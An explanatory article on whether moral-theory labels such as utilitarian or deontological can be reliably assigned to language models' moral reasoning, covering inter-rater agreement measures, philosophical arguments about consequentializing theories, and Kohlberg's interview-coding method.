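# Can normative theory labels be reliably assigned to language model moral reasoning?

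## What a theory label claims and how agreement is measured

Normative ethics is the branch of philosophy that studies which acts are right and why. Its best-known theories include utilitarianism, deontology, virtue ethics and care ethics. Researchers who study large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) often use these names to describe how a model reasons about a moral problem. A theory label assigns a piece of moral reasoning to one of the theories. Researchers assign the labels themselves, recruit people to do it, use a second model, or ask the first model to name its own theory. Whoever assigns the label, whether a person or a model, is a rater, and the raters' written rules are the codebook. The labels are useful only if different raters would assign the same ones and the labels accurately describe the reasoning.

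A single answer is enough to show the difficulty. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, put 100 moral scenarios to five models. Each model had to give a verdict (whether the act is permissible), two or three sentences of reasons, a one-sentence principle, and a theory label from a list of six: utilitarian, deontological, virtue ethics, care ethics, contractualist or other. One scenario was the switch trolley case, in which a runaway trolley is heading for five workers and a lever would divert it onto a side track where one worker stands. GPT-5.5, a model from OpenAI, answered that pulling the lever is permissible, chose the label "utilitarian" and put its confidence at 5 out of 5. Its first reason fits that label, since fewer people die. Its second is odder. The person on the side track, GPT-5.5 wrote, "is not being used as a means" as directly as the victims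 in certain other versions of the problem. (The paper's appendix cuts the sentence off a few words later, so what GPT-5.5 concluded from this is missing.)

Concern about using people as means belongs to deontology, and above all to Kant. *A Kantian Solution to the Trolley Problem* (Kleingeld, 2020) bases its solution to the whole family of trolley cases on the Kantian ban on using a person merely as a means. A strict utilitarian has no reason to raise this concern. The label "utilitarian" fits GPT-5.5's stated principle of choosing whatever minimizes loss of life when every option involves harm. "Deontological" fits if the remark about means is a condition of the permission. A codebook that allows two labels would let the rater give both.

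GPT-5.5's answer to the footbridge case, where the only way to stop the trolley is to push a stranger into its path, makes the second reading more plausible than it first looks. GPT-5.5 answered that pushing is not permissible because it would use an innocent person as a means, and labelled that answer deontological. But every option in the footbridge case also involves harm, and the principle from the switch case, taken literally, would favour pushing. The switch answer may have depended on the remark about means all along, or GPT-5.5 may produce whatever justification usually goes with each famous case. A rater who has only the switch answer cannot tell which explanation is correct.

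### The four theories

Classic utilitarians held that an act is right if and only if it produces a greater balance of good over bad, added up over everyone, than any alternative available to the agent. They took pleasure to be the only good and pain the only bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* entry splits this view into eleven claims, most pairs of which are logically independent, and later theorists have dropped one or another of them. For a response to count as utilitarian, it should compare the outcomes for everyone affected and treat that comparison as decisive, so that promises, rights and intentions count only through their effects. Mentioning that five is more than one doesn't meet this standard, because almost any moral theory gives some weight to the number of deaths.

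Deontologists judge a choice by whether it conforms to a moral norm, such as a duty, a right or a prohibition, and on the most familiar versions some choices are wrong however good their consequences. A deontological response therefore has to cite a norm and give it weight that a better outcome would not automatically cancel. The response can still permit the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) explains that deontologists also recognize permissions, and that many of them think one may turn the trolley because doing so merely redirects an existing threat from many people to one. Others reach the same answer through the doctrine of double effect, which forbids intending a death as an end or a means but can allow a death that one only foresees. The verdict "permissible" is therefore no evidence of utilitarianism. If anything, a utilitarian should call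 turning the trolley required, since consequentialist theories seem to make every act either required or forbidden, but the yes-or-no field in Madur's form could not distinguish "required" from "permissible".

Virtue ethicists begin with what kind of person one is and should be, and usually treat the right act as the one a person of good character would do. A response counts as virtue ethics if its verdict rests on character, but not if it only mentions a word like "courage" in passing. For example, a response counts if it rejects pushing the stranger because that would be callous, or rejects standing by because that would be cowardly.

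Care ethicists begin with relationships between particular people and the needs of those who depend on others. A response counts as care ethics only if its reason comes from such a relationship or dependence; general concern about harm isn't enough. The switch case gives a care ethicist little to consider because its six workers are anonymous. There is more to consider in another of Madur's scenarios, in which an unemployed parent steals because the children have gone two days without food. DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote that the parent's "primary moral duty" is to care for the vulnerable children. The word "duty" suggests deontology, while the children's dependence suggests care ethics. A rater can't settle the label by assigning family ties to care ethics, because parents' special obligations to their own children are also the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's stock example of a deontological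 obligation. Unless the codebook has a rule for such cases, two careful raters could easily choose different labels.

### Four things a label can describe

If a researcher reports that GPT-5.5 was utilitarian about the switch case, the report might mean that GPT-5.5 gave the verdict a utilitarian would give. To support that claim, the researcher needs verdicts on cases where the theories give different answers. The switch case alone can't support it, because utilitarians and many deontologists would both pull the lever. The footbridge case is more useful because utilitarians and deontologists disagree about it more often.

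The report might instead concern the rationale, the reason that GPT-5.5 stated in support of its verdict. The evidence is then the text itself, along with a codebook and at least two raters who apply it independently. Matching verdicts can't replace this evidence, because two judges can both call an act wrong while one sees a breach of trust and the other sees disrespect. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) therefore asked people and models to judge the same moral scenarios and also to mark their reasons.

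Another kind of label is the self-label, the theory that a model names when asked which one it used. Identifying the self-label takes no interpretation, since the model picks it from a list, as GPT-5.5 did when it picked "utilitarian". Understanding what that choice means does take interpretation. Madur warns that two models may both choose "utilitarian" for materially different reasoning, and found that switching on a model's thinking mode changed its self-labels more often than its verdicts.

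Most readers will probably take a theory label as a claim about the process that produced the answer. Reading the answer, however carefully, cannot establish that claim. A researcher would have to change one feature of the case, such as whether the one person's death is a means to saving the five, hold everything else fixed, and see whether the verdict changes, or else examine the model's internal activations. Machidon and colleagues explicitly decline to treat stated rationales as the causes of a model's output. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, go further and conclude that the explanations are rationalizations fitted to the verdict. They ran everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum through four models under different prompt formats and found that the moral vocabulary of the explanations shifted with the format.

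In the switch case, GPT-5.5's self-label is indisputably utilitarian, its verdict fits two theories, its rationale is mixed, and its process is unknown. A paper that reports "utilitarian" in a results column without saying which of these it means leaves most of its claim unstated.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which repeated or independent coding gives the same labels, and validity is the degree to which a label captures what it is supposed to capture. In their survey of agreement measures, *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, Artstein and Poesio treat reliability as a precondition for showing validity, because if raters disagree, either some of them are wrong or the scheme does not suit the material. But reliability does not guarantee validity, since raters who share a prejudice can agree completely and all be mistaken.

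To compare self-labels with reasoning traces (the text a model produces while working towards an answer), Madur listed cue words for each theory, counted how often they occurred in each trace, and gave the trace the label with the most hits. "Consequentialist", "outcome" and "maximize" count towards utilitarianism, while "duty", "dignity" and "mere means" count towards deontology. Two people who run this count on the same text will get the same label.

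The list mislabels the answer that Qwen3.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, gave in the footbridge case. (This is an answer and not a trace, but the counting works the same way.) Qwen3.5 wrote that pushing the stranger violates a fundamental right to life, that it treats the stranger merely as a means, and that morality prohibits it "regardless of the consequentialist benefit" of saving five. This reasoning is clearly deontological. But "merely as a means" does not match the cue "mere means", and none of the other deontological cues occurs. The only match is "consequentialist", so the answer is labeled utilitarian. The count is perfectly reliable, because repeating it always gives the same label, but that label is wrong. Madur anticipated errors of this kind and presents the count only as a rough directional check.

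Human raters can make the same mistake. If their codebook says "label an answer utilitarian if it mentions how many lives are saved", they will agree on many answers that no utilitarian would recognize as utilitarian. Artstein and Poesio note that raters can also agree for reasons other than the codebook. Long-term collaborators may agree because they all know the purpose of the research, and discussing cases before comparing labels invalidates the test. They summarize Krippendorff's advice as using three or more raters who work independently, following written instructions fixed in advance.

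### Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure of reliability is raw agreement, the share of items to which two raters give the same label. Its weakness is that some agreement comes free. Two raters who pick between two labels by tossing coins will agree about half the time, and with three equally likely labels they will agree about a third of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

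The numerator is the raters' actual agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. In an invented example, two raters each label 100 passages.

| | Rater B: utilitarian | Rater B: deontological | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: utilitarian | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Rater A: deontological | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The raters agree on 45 + 35 = 80 passages, so observed agreement is 0.80. Chance agreement is the agreement expected if each rater kept the same overall proportions but assigned labels without reading the passages. Both would then choose "utilitarian" with probability 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30 and "deontological" with probability 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20, so chance agreement is 0.50. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60, which means the raters got 60 percent of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

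### When nearly everything gets the same label

Kappa can be very low despite high raw agreement when one label dominates. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used a model to rewrite their Reddit dilemmas in controlled ways, and two people checked 100 of the rewrites. One question was whether each rewrite had changed the intended feature. The first rater said yes to all 100 and the second to 98, so raw agreement was 98 percent, but kappa was 0.00. This was a quality check unrelated to moral theories, but the same arithmetic applies to theory labels.

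The kappa of zero is correct. A rater who always says yes will agree with a rater who says yes 98 percent of the time on 98 percent of items, whatever the items are. Chance agreement is therefore 1.00 × 0.98 = 0.98, the same as observed agreement, so the numerator of kappa is zero. Kappa is exactly zero whenever one rater uses a single label throughout and the other varies at all. If both raters use the same single label throughout, kappa is zero divided by zero and so undefined, as happened on another of the five checks. *Move Fast and Mend Things*, a 2026 paper that uses social media comments to track AI harms, also reports a kappa of zero where one annotator always gave the most common answer.

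The paper reports kappa alongside Gwet's AC1, a different chance-corrected coefficient that stays high when labels are this lopsided, and judges the annotation reliable on that basis.

That conclusion is reasonable about how often the raters agree, but it leaves open whether they can tell the categories apart. Artstein and Poesio argue that agreement on the rare label is the test of this. In the 98 percent case, the two raters never agreed that a rewrite had failed, and there may have been no failed rewrites to find. Because the sample could not show whether the raters were good at identifying failures, the zero is not evidence that they were bad at it.

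Skew does not explain every low kappa, though. The same two raters also marked whether each rewrite had introduced unintended changes. They agreed on 75 percent of items, with a kappa of −0.04, which van Nuenen and Sachdeva attribute to skewed labels, like the other low values. But the first rater flagged 19 rewrites and the second flagged 8, and since they disagreed on 25 in total, they must have both flagged only one rewrite.

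Theory labels are prone to the same problem. Utilitarian and deontological labels made up at least three quarters of the self-labels in Madur's data, so virtue ethics and care ethics were rare. If two raters each mark 5 out of 100 answers as care ethics, agree on only 2 of them, and both give all their other answers the same common label, raw agreement is 94 percent but kappa is about 0.37. Kappa is the better guide to whether a "care ethics" label from this pair can be trusted. Researchers should publish the full table of labels and make sure the sample contains enough of the rare ones.

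### More raters, more labels, and where to draw the line

Kappa in its original form compares two raters, while Krippendorff's alpha can be used with any number of raters and allows missing labels. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, defines alpha as one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa estimates chance from how often each rater uses each label, whereas alpha pools everyone's labels. In one of Krippendorff's worked examples, four observers sort twelve items into five categories and leave 7 of the 48 cells empty. One item is dropped because it has only one label. Alpha is 0.743 when all mismatches count equally, and 0.849 when the categories are treated as points on a numerical scale, so that near misses count for less. Theory labels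 have no such order, so the first version is the right one for them.

In their basic form, both measures assume one label per item. GPT-5.5's switch answer shows why a codebook might allow several. Jaccard overlap is a simple way to compare the resulting sets. It is the number of labels that the two raters share divided by the number that appear in either set. If one rater labels the switch answer "utilitarian" and the other labels it "utilitarian" and "deontological", the overlap is one half, whereas a single-label measure could only count it as a match or a miss. Machidon and colleagues use Jaccard overlap for a question on which annotators could tick any of ten moral principles, and their human annotators reached 0.42 on everyday cases of right and wrong. That figure is not corrected for chance, and raters who tick many boxes will overlap more than raters who tick few, whether or not they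 read the cases in the same way.

Papers commonly cite 0.60, 0.67 or 0.80 as the threshold for adequate agreement, but none of these follows from the mathematics. The 0.60 threshold comes from Landis and Koch, who called kappa values from 0.6 to 0.8 "substantial" but said their divisions were arbitrary, as *Reliability and validity of a nutrition and physical activity environmental self-assessment* points out. On McHugh's stricter scale, which *Evaluating inter-rater reliability* sets out for clinical laboratories, 0.60 to 0.79 is only "moderate". The other two thresholds come from Krippendorff, who allowed tentative conclusions between 0.67 and 0.80 and later described even 0.80 as "a pretty low standard". Artstein and Poesio call choosing an adequate level "little more than a black art" and warn against applying the thresholds to measures that give partial credit. In one of their experiments,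 alpha ranged from 0.122 to 0.998 on the same annotations, depending on how they counted a near miss.

The invented table above has a kappa of 0.60, which is at the border of "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale, "moderate" on McHugh's, and too low even for tentative conclusions by Krippendorff's rule. The table's cells are more useful than any of these three classifications. Rater A called 15 passages utilitarian that rater B called deontological, while the opposite happened only 5 times. The most likely explanation is that A has a looser idea of what makes a passage utilitarian, perhaps counting any mention of lives saved, which the researcher can check by rereading those 15 passages.

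## Whether moral theories leave distinguishable marks in reasoning

A utilitarian and a deontologist would often write the same thing, so rereading a disputed passage often won't settle its label. Suppose Nadia thinks her brother's novel is bad, and he asks for her opinion. Someone asks a model what she should tell him, and it answers: "Nadia should tell him the truth. He trusts her, and he would be badly hurt if he found out she had lied."

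Three raters could label the same piece of moral reasoning differently. One sees an appeal to honesty and writes "deontological", another sees a prediction of hurt and writes "utilitarian", and a third notices that the dilemma involves a brother and writes "care ethics". Training could get the raters to agree, which would raise reliability. But several arguments in moral philosophy suggest that even careful reading can't show which label is correct, because the same words, and often the same verdicts, fit more than one theory. Philosophers call this underdetermination, by analogy with rival scientific theories that fit the same observations.

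### Turning a duty into a ranking of outcomes

Consequentialists agree with utilitarians that an act is right if and only if no available alternative has a better outcome, but they need not measure "better" by total welfare. This flexibility makes it possible to "consequentialize" a theory, which means building a consequentialist theory with the same verdicts. In *Consequentializing moral theories*, Portmore (2007) proposes doing this by taking whatever is relevant to whether an act is right in the original theory and making it relevant to how outcomes rank instead.

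A deontologist who accepts a duty not to lie thinks it would be wrong for Nadia to lie even if the lie did no harm. To reach the same verdict, a consequentialist first needs a wide notion of an outcome. A harmless lie causes nothing bad, so the outcome must cover everything that would be the case if Nadia lied, including the fact that she lied. James Dreier, who started the recent debate, calls that fact a constitutive consequence. Baumann (2025), in *Going Algorithmic*, retells Dreier's example of a badminton player who values practice partly for the fitness it brings and partly because practising is itself part of a good life.

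The next step is to rank the outcomes. Other things equal, an outcome with a lie ranks below one without. How far below depends on how strict the duty is. If the deontologist allows lies in emergencies, a lie gets a large but finite negative value. If the ban is absolute, every outcome with a lie ranks below every outcome without one, whatever else they contain.

This still produces the wrong verdict in one kind of case. Suppose Nadia could, by lying once, prevent two cousins from each telling her brother a similar lie. Two lies are worse than one, so the ranking favours her lying, and most deontologists think she shouldn't. Making lies worse across the board changes nothing, because it also makes the cousins' lies worse. Making only Nadia's lies worse fails too, since a cousin would then have to lie in order to prevent hers. The usual repair is to give each person a separate ranking. In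 Nadia's, her own lie is worse than two lies by other people, and in each cousin's ranking that cousin's own lie is the worse one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* offers a reason for this beyond convenience, namely that people bear a special responsibility for what they themselves do. (The rankings also need a date, because most deontologists think Nadia may not lie today even to save herself from lying twice tomorrow.)

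If the repairs work, the deontologist and the consequentialist agree about every possible lie. Both can give "it would be a lie" as their reason.

The manoeuvre also works in reverse. Portmore's example, which Baumann discusses, begins with Kant's principle that one must treat humanity as an end in itself. It then adds that people do this if and only if they give equal consideration to everyone's interest in maximizing total utility. The resulting theory keeps Kant's vocabulary but gives the same verdicts as utilitarianism. Not every principle can be adapted this way. Baumann imagines a theory on which acts are right because they benefit God's chosen people. This theory could never match utilitarianism, which would sometimes require one of the chosen to suffer for the sake of outsiders.

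This threatens the label "consequentialist" more than the label "utilitarian". The theory built for Nadia is consequentialist, but no utilitarian would accept it, because it treats a harmless lie as bad in itself. Given enough text, a rater who reserves "utilitarian" for reasoning in which everyone's welfare determines what is right can still distinguish such reasoning from Nadia's. The problem is worse for a codebook that treats any mention of outcomes as a sign of utilitarianism, as Madur's cue list does with the word "outcome".

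### Views that resist the recipe

Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, argues that the recipe has limits. In Brown's model, an agent *i* chooses from a finite set *A* of possible worlds, one for each available act, and a moral theory picks out the right ones, *R*ᵢ(*A*). A theory is consequentialist if exactly one complete ranking of worlds fits it, so that for every agent and every set of options the right choices are the top-ranked ones. Brown proves that this is equivalent to meeting three conditions:

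- **Agent neutrality:** *R*ᵢ(*A*) = *R*ⱼ(*A*). Given the same worlds to choose from, it makes no difference who is choosing.
- **No moral dilemmas:** *R*ᵢ(*A*) is never empty. Something on offer is always right.
- **Dominance:** if *x* is right and *y* is wrong when both are available, then *y* is wrong in every other choice where *x* is available.

Nadia's duty breaks agent neutrality because, given a choice between a world in which only she lies and one in which only her cousin lies, she should choose the second and her cousin should choose the first. Brown considers giving each person their own ranking of worlds, but rejects this repair because there would then be no single thing, the good, that everyone ought to maximize. The repair also conflicts with Brown's definition, which requires exactly one scheme of rankings to fit the theory. If one scheme of personal rankings fits, many do,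 because how a world ranks for Nadia compared with how some world ranks for her cousin doesn't affect what either of them should do.

Whether moral theories can be told apart in reasoning depends largely on what counts as consequentialism. Dreier and Portmore both include views that let each agent rank outcomes differently. *Structures of normative theories* (Dreier 1993) also argues that the distinction between agent-centered and agent-neutral theories is more important than whether a theory is consequentialist. That distinction has some appeal for labelling, because a labeller can check whether the reasoning treats it as relevant that Nadia herself would be telling the lie.

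Absolute prohibitions can violate the condition on dilemmas. Suppose lying and promise-breaking are both always wrong, and Nadia has promised their mother that she will praise the book. She must then either lie or break her promise, so everything she can do is wrong. A complete ranking of finitely many options always has a top option, so it cannot make every option wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry reports two replies from consequentializers. Dreier dismisses as implausible any theory that allows such dilemmas. Others propose a circular ranking, in which each option is below another, though Brown would not count this as a ranking.

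Dominance is the least intuitive condition, and Brown illustrates it with a made-up theory called satisficing utilitarianism. Under this theory, an act is right if it produces at least 0.8 times as much well-being as any alternative.

| Total well-being of the three options | Minimum for a right act | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 80, 120 | 0.8 × 120 = 96 | 100, 120 | 80 |
| 100, 80, 60 | 0.8 × 100 = 80 | 100, 80 | 60 |

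Both choices include the options worth 100 and 80. Only the 100 is right in the first choice, but both are right in the second. No fixed ranking can produce this, because the 80 would have to be both worse than the 100 and tied with it.

*What Matters and How it Matters* (Dietrich and List, 2017) takes an example with the same structure from Amartya Sen. A polite guest may take the medium slice of cake if a bigger one is on the plate, but not if the medium slice is the biggest left. We can always keep a ranking by treating "medium, with a bigger one there" and "medium, with no bigger one there" as different options. But if every option's description includes its whole context, no option ever appears twice, and the ranking just lists the verdicts in a different format.

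None of this helps a rater much with a single passage. Violations of agent neutrality and dominance show up only across two or more choices, and Nadia's adviser has described one. A dilemma is the exception, because "whatever she does, she will have done wrong" is alone evidence against consequentialism as Brown defines it. Brown's definition also requires only that the right acts be the ones with the best outcomes. It does not require that they be right *because* their outcomes are best, which is the part of a rationale that raters care about most.

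### Same verdicts, different explanations

Dreier thinks that two theories with all the same verdicts are the same view in different notation, just as 100 degrees Celsius and 212 degrees Fahrenheit are the same temperature. If so, the "because" doesn't mark a real difference between them, and raters who disagree about which of the two a rationale expresses disagree only about notation.

Baumann, Portmore, and Dietrich and List all reject this because, they argue, a moral theory also has to explain what makes acts right. They seem to have the stronger argument, at least for the purposes for which people label reasoning. Someone might refuse to kill one stranger, even though the mafia will kill five others as a result, out of respect for the stranger or from a wish to keep their own hands clean. Most people would want to know which, even if the two motives never led to different acts.

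If the explanation matters, a label can be right or wrong, but a rater needs more than verdicts to tell which. Dietrich and List represent a moral theory by specifying which properties of the options matter in each context and how sets of those properties weigh against one another. Two theories can agree on the properties and differ only in the weighing. For example, one person might want as few rights violations as possible, while another accepts only options with none. Both would cite the same facts in their reasons, so the rater would also need to know how each person weighs those facts.

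A short rationale usually mentions a few of the properties but not how they are weighed. Nadia's adviser mentions trust and hurt, which both favour telling the truth, so the answer contains no information about which would outweigh the other if they conflicted.

The same framework is useful for GPT-5.5's answer to the switch case, which appeals to a principle of minimizing loss of life. Portmore points out in *Deontology Is Compatible with Act-Consequentialism* that, for a classical utilitarian, flipping the switch is ultimately right because it maximizes the good, not because it saves the most lives. Saving the most lives would be wrong if it failed to maximize the good. So even the most utilitarian-sounding sentence in GPT-5.5's answer doesn't give the utilitarian's ultimate reason for flipping the switch.

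Portmore mainly argues there that the labels are not exclusive. He describes a view he calls Kantsequentialism, on which an act is right if no alternative has a higher-ranked outcome. Outcomes in which the agent treats someone as a mere means rank low because persons are owed respect. Portmore counts the view as act-consequentialist because of what it identifies as the right-making feature, and as deontological because its prohibition on treating people as mere means ultimately comes from respect for persons. A commenter on the post agreed that the view is consequentialist but thought it only mimics deontology, since real deontologists hold that some reasons, such as having made a promise, don't depend on outcomes at all. A rater who can assign only one label would have to take a side in this disagreement before coding any passages.

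### Utilitarians who follow rules

Raters could not infer how someone thinks from day to day even if they knew which theory that person accepted. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, accused the theory's critics of confusing an account of what makes acts right with a procedure for making decisions. Philosophers now usually call these a criterion of rightness and a decision procedure. A correct criterion can still be a poor thing to think about while deciding. Brown gives the example of falling asleep, which gets harder the more people try to do it.

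A utilitarian in Nadia's position has little time, imperfect foresight and a strong interest in avoiding an awkward conversation, so she may well do more good over a lifetime by never lying to her family than by calculating the welfare effects of each lie. R. M. Hare built a theory on this idea. At his intuitive level, people follow fairly simple moral principles and feel guilty when they break them. At the critical level, they use utilitarian reasoning to choose those principles and settle conflicts between them. Peter Railton's "sophisticated consequentialist" similarly usually acts out of love or loyalty without calculating, but would change this way of living if it turned out to be morally indefensible. *Act utilitarianism* (Eggleston, 2014) classifies such views as indirect utilitarianism.

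One of Hare's utilitarians could therefore have written the answer about Nadia. They could also have sincerely written something much starker, such as "it is wrong to lie to people who trust you".

Talk of character is also an unreliable sign of virtue ethics. Adams (1976), in *Motive Utilitarianism*, examines ways of applying the test of utility to motives, and quotes Bentham's view that motives are good or bad only because of their effects. On that approach, "a kind sister would tell him" can be shorthand for a claim about which traits do the most good. Nilekani, in *Second Order Consequentialism*, argues that people should adopt whichever moral theory would have the best consequences. Someone who followed this advice could become a thorough deontologist for a consequentialist reason.

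How damaging this is depends on what the label is for. If the adviser reached a verdict by applying a rule, "rule-based" accurately describes the reasoning, whatever the adviser's criterion of rightness. But it does not follow that the reasoning is "deontological", if that means the rule is what ultimately makes the act right. A human utilitarian has a view about why the rule is worth following, which can be discovered, but a language model that writes "lying is wrong" may have no criterion behind the rule.

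### Deontologists who count harms

The opposite inference, from talk of harm to utilitarianism, fails because most deontologists care about harm too. W. D. Ross's 1930 work is still the standard example of a pluralist theory. He listed several basic duties, which he called prima facie duties: to keep promises, make amends for wrongs, show gratitude, distribute benefits justly, improve oneself, help others and avoid injuring them. When two duties conflict, the weightier one determines what the person ought to do, but the other still counts. Ross can therefore say that a promise mattered even when breaking it was right.

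Both reasons in the answer about Nadia are consistent with Ross's theory. "He trusts her" fits the duty of fidelity, under which Ross included telling the truth, and "he would be badly hurt" fits the duty not to injure. Ross gave no formula for weighing the duties, so it is hard to rule out his theory from any one verdict. A follower of Ross could also have explained the answer if the adviser had recommended a comforting lie.

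Threshold deontologists are hard to label even with a careful codebook. They think a prohibition holds until enough is at stake. On this view, one may not torture a person to save two others, but perhaps one may to save a thousand. Above the threshold, a threshold deontologist decides by comparing outcomes, which is exactly what a rater using a strict definition of "utilitarian" would look for. The threshold deontologist and the utilitarian differ in their verdicts on the smaller case.

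### Care ethics and virtue ethics

The remaining reading of Nadia's answer is that it depends on who is asking. Philosophers disagree about whether this reading gives one label or two. Michael Slote has treated care ethics as a form of virtue ethics, in which an act is right or wrong depending on whether it expresses a caring motive or shows the lack of one. Virginia Held objects that a caring relation between two people is not a character trait of either person. Nel Noddings also starts from the relation and holds that caring is complete only when the person cared for receives it as care, so good intentions alone are not enough.

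"He trusts her" fits both care ethics and virtue ethics, because it describes a relation between two people and also something a decent sister would be sensitive to. If Slote is right that care ethics is a form of virtue ethics, raters whose codebook makes them choose between "care" and "virtue" are choosing between a theory and one of its own varieties. If Held is right that the two are distinct, the choice is genuine, but a two-sentence answer rarely contains enough information to make it. Slote and Noddings would differ if Nadia spoke with real concern and her brother only felt brushed off. Slote can say that her motive was caring and require nothing more, while Noddings would consider the caring itself incomplete.

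Raters may therefore often disagree on these two labels even when they read carefully. Researchers who need the distinction should say in the codebook whose version of care ethics they are using, and others can merge the labels.

### What follow-up questions can recover

A good reply is that a theory is more than the reasons it supplies for one case. Theories differ in what they treat as basic, and so in what would change their verdicts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry gives the extreme example of a believer who thinks that acts are right because God wills them, and that God, being good, wills everyone to maximize happiness. This believer and an ordinary utilitarian approve of exactly the same acts. But if the believer came to think that God willed people to torture children for fun, the believer would have to accept that torturing children was right, while the utilitarian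 would not.

Nadia's adviser is open to the same kind of questioning. Each row of the following table changes one thing about the case.

| Change to the case | Who has reason to think again | Who doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| The brother would never find out, and the lie would leave everyone happier | A utilitarian who judges each act by its effects | Someone who accepts an absolute ban on lying |
| The novelist is a stranger on a train | A care ethicist | A utilitarian, if the effects on welfare are the same |
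| One lie by Nadia would prevent two similar lies by her cousins | Anyone who wants as few lies as possible | A deontologist who thinks Nadia must not lie herself |
| Nadia wants to tell the truth in order to humiliate him | A virtue ethicist, especially one who follows Slote | A utilitarian, if the effects on welfare are the same |

Identifying some theorists' views takes more than one question. Hare's utilitarian might refuse to lie even when discovery is impossible, reasoning that people who allow themselves such exceptions usually misjudge the odds. A second question is whether the rule would still bind if general obedience to it made people worse off. Hare's utilitarian would then give up the rule, but a deontologist would not have to.

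For a threshold deontologist, the useful test is a series of cases with rising stakes. A utilitarian should switch to lying as soon as the lie does slightly more good than the truth. Someone with a threshold will hold out for longer and then switch, and where the switch comes is informative. Ross's followers should also hold out near the point of balance, because on his view breaking a promise is wrong even when it would do just as much good as keeping it. Two cases far apart, such as a trivial lie and a lie that saves a thousand lives, would make all of these people look alike. (Experimenters already use paired cases, mostly sacrificial dilemmas, though not always with this much attention to spacing.)

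Paired cases cannot separate a theory from a successfully consequentialized copy of it, since the copy gives the same verdict in every possible case. Only asking why the act is right could do that. This matters less in practice than it might seem, because Dietrich and List show that whether such copies are available depends heavily on which properties may count as reasons. If "being this option in this context" is allowed, almost any structure can be fitted to almost any set of verdicts. If only recognizable reasons such as welfare, promises and entitlements are allowed, some differences between theories show up in the pattern of verdicts. One such difference is whether only features of the options matter or the context of choice matters too. Other differences stay hidden, since a theory on which different things matter in different contexts always has a counterpart, with identical verdicts,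 on which the same things matter everywhere.

In a labelling study, whoever writes the codebook decides which reasons count as recognizable and assigns considerations to theories. The resulting label means something like "closest to utilitarianism, among the theories we considered", which is a weaker claim than "utilitarian" but can be supported by evidence.

A language model's answers are also harder to interpret because they may not come from one settled view. If its answers are that Nadia should tell her brother the truth but may lie to the stranger, the difference may be due to the relationship or to the change in wording. Asking each version several times, in different words, would show whether the difference is larger than the model's ordinary variation.

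## Coding interviews: Kohlberg's stages and the care and justice orientations

Decades before language models existed, psychologists gave people moral dilemmas, asked follow-up questions and labelled the answers. Their best-known method is the Moral Judgment Interview, which Lawrence Kohlberg developed from his 1958 doctoral research. Kohlberg wanted to know how moral thinking develops with age, so his labels are stages of development rather than moral theories. But his raters, like people who label a model's answers, had to read free text and decide what kind of moral reasoning it contained. Kohlberg's group spent nearly thirty years on the codebook for making those decisions.

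### The interview and its stages

Kohlberg's first sample was 72 Chicago boys aged 10, 13 and 16 (Crain, 1985, *Kohlberg's Stages of Moral Development*). The interview's most famous dilemma concerns Heinz, whose wife is dying of cancer. A druggist charges $2,000 for a small dose of a drug that might save her, ten times what it cost him to make. Heinz can raise only about $1,000, and the druggist won't lower the price or let him pay the rest later, so Heinz breaks in and steals the drug. The interviewer asks whether Heinz should have done that and why, then whether he had a right to steal the drug, whether he violated the druggist's rights, and what sentence a judge should give him.

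Kohlberg sorted the answers into six stages. The sample answers below paraphrase Crain's.

| Stage | What makes an act right | A typical answer about Heinz |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Obeying authority and avoiding punishment | Stealing is bad because you get punished |
| 2 | Serving one's own interests through fair deals | He should steal it, because his wife might return the favour |
| 3 | Good motives and concern for people close to one | He was a good man for wanting to save her |
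| 4 | Keeping the law so that society holds together | If everyone broke the law for good reasons, there would be chaos |
| 5 | Rights and procedures that a good society would uphold | Her right to live comes before property |
| 6 | Universal principles of justice | All three would agree to save her if none knew which of them they would be |

Neither the verdict nor the wording of an answer determines its stage. A child at stage 1 usually condemns the theft, but can also approve of it because Heinz asked first, didn't take anything big and won't get punished. "It's against the law" is a typical answer at both stage 1 and stage 4, so the interviewer asks why the law matters to tell them apart. A child at stage 1 can add only that people who steal go to jail, while someone at stage 4 explains what would happen to a society without laws. People at stages 4 and 5 both talk about a "right to life",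 but those at stage 4 base it on the authority of their own society or religion.

By the time Crain was writing, Kohlberg had stopped scoring stage 6. He and other researchers weren't finding people who consistently reasoned that way, and he had concluded that his dilemmas couldn't separate stage 6 from stage 5. He kept stage 6 in the theory but scored answers at either stage as stage 5. Researchers whose dilemmas can't separate two theory labels could likewise keep the distinction in theory but score both as one label.

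### From a transcript to a score

Kohlberg's final method, Standard Issue Scoring, takes 17 steps. Elm and Weber (1994) summarize them in *Measuring Moral Judgment*, based on Anne Colby and Kohlberg's 1987 manual. In steps 1 to 6, the rater breaks the interview into separate judgments. In steps 7 to 14, the rater matches these with example judgments in the manual, called criterion judgments. In steps 15 to 17, the rater converts the matches into stage scores.

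Before looking for a match, the rater classifies each judgment by issue, norm and element. Crain quotes a typical stage 3 remark: "I don't think any husband should sit back and watch his wife die." The issue is the side of the dilemma that the speaker defends. The Heinz dilemma sets life against law, and this speaker defends life. The norm is the value the speaker uses to defend that side, and the mention of a husband and wife suggests affiliation. The element is the kind of reason that supports the norm. A rater could reasonably hesitate over the element here, because "should" expresses a duty while "any husband" appeals to what a decent husband is like.

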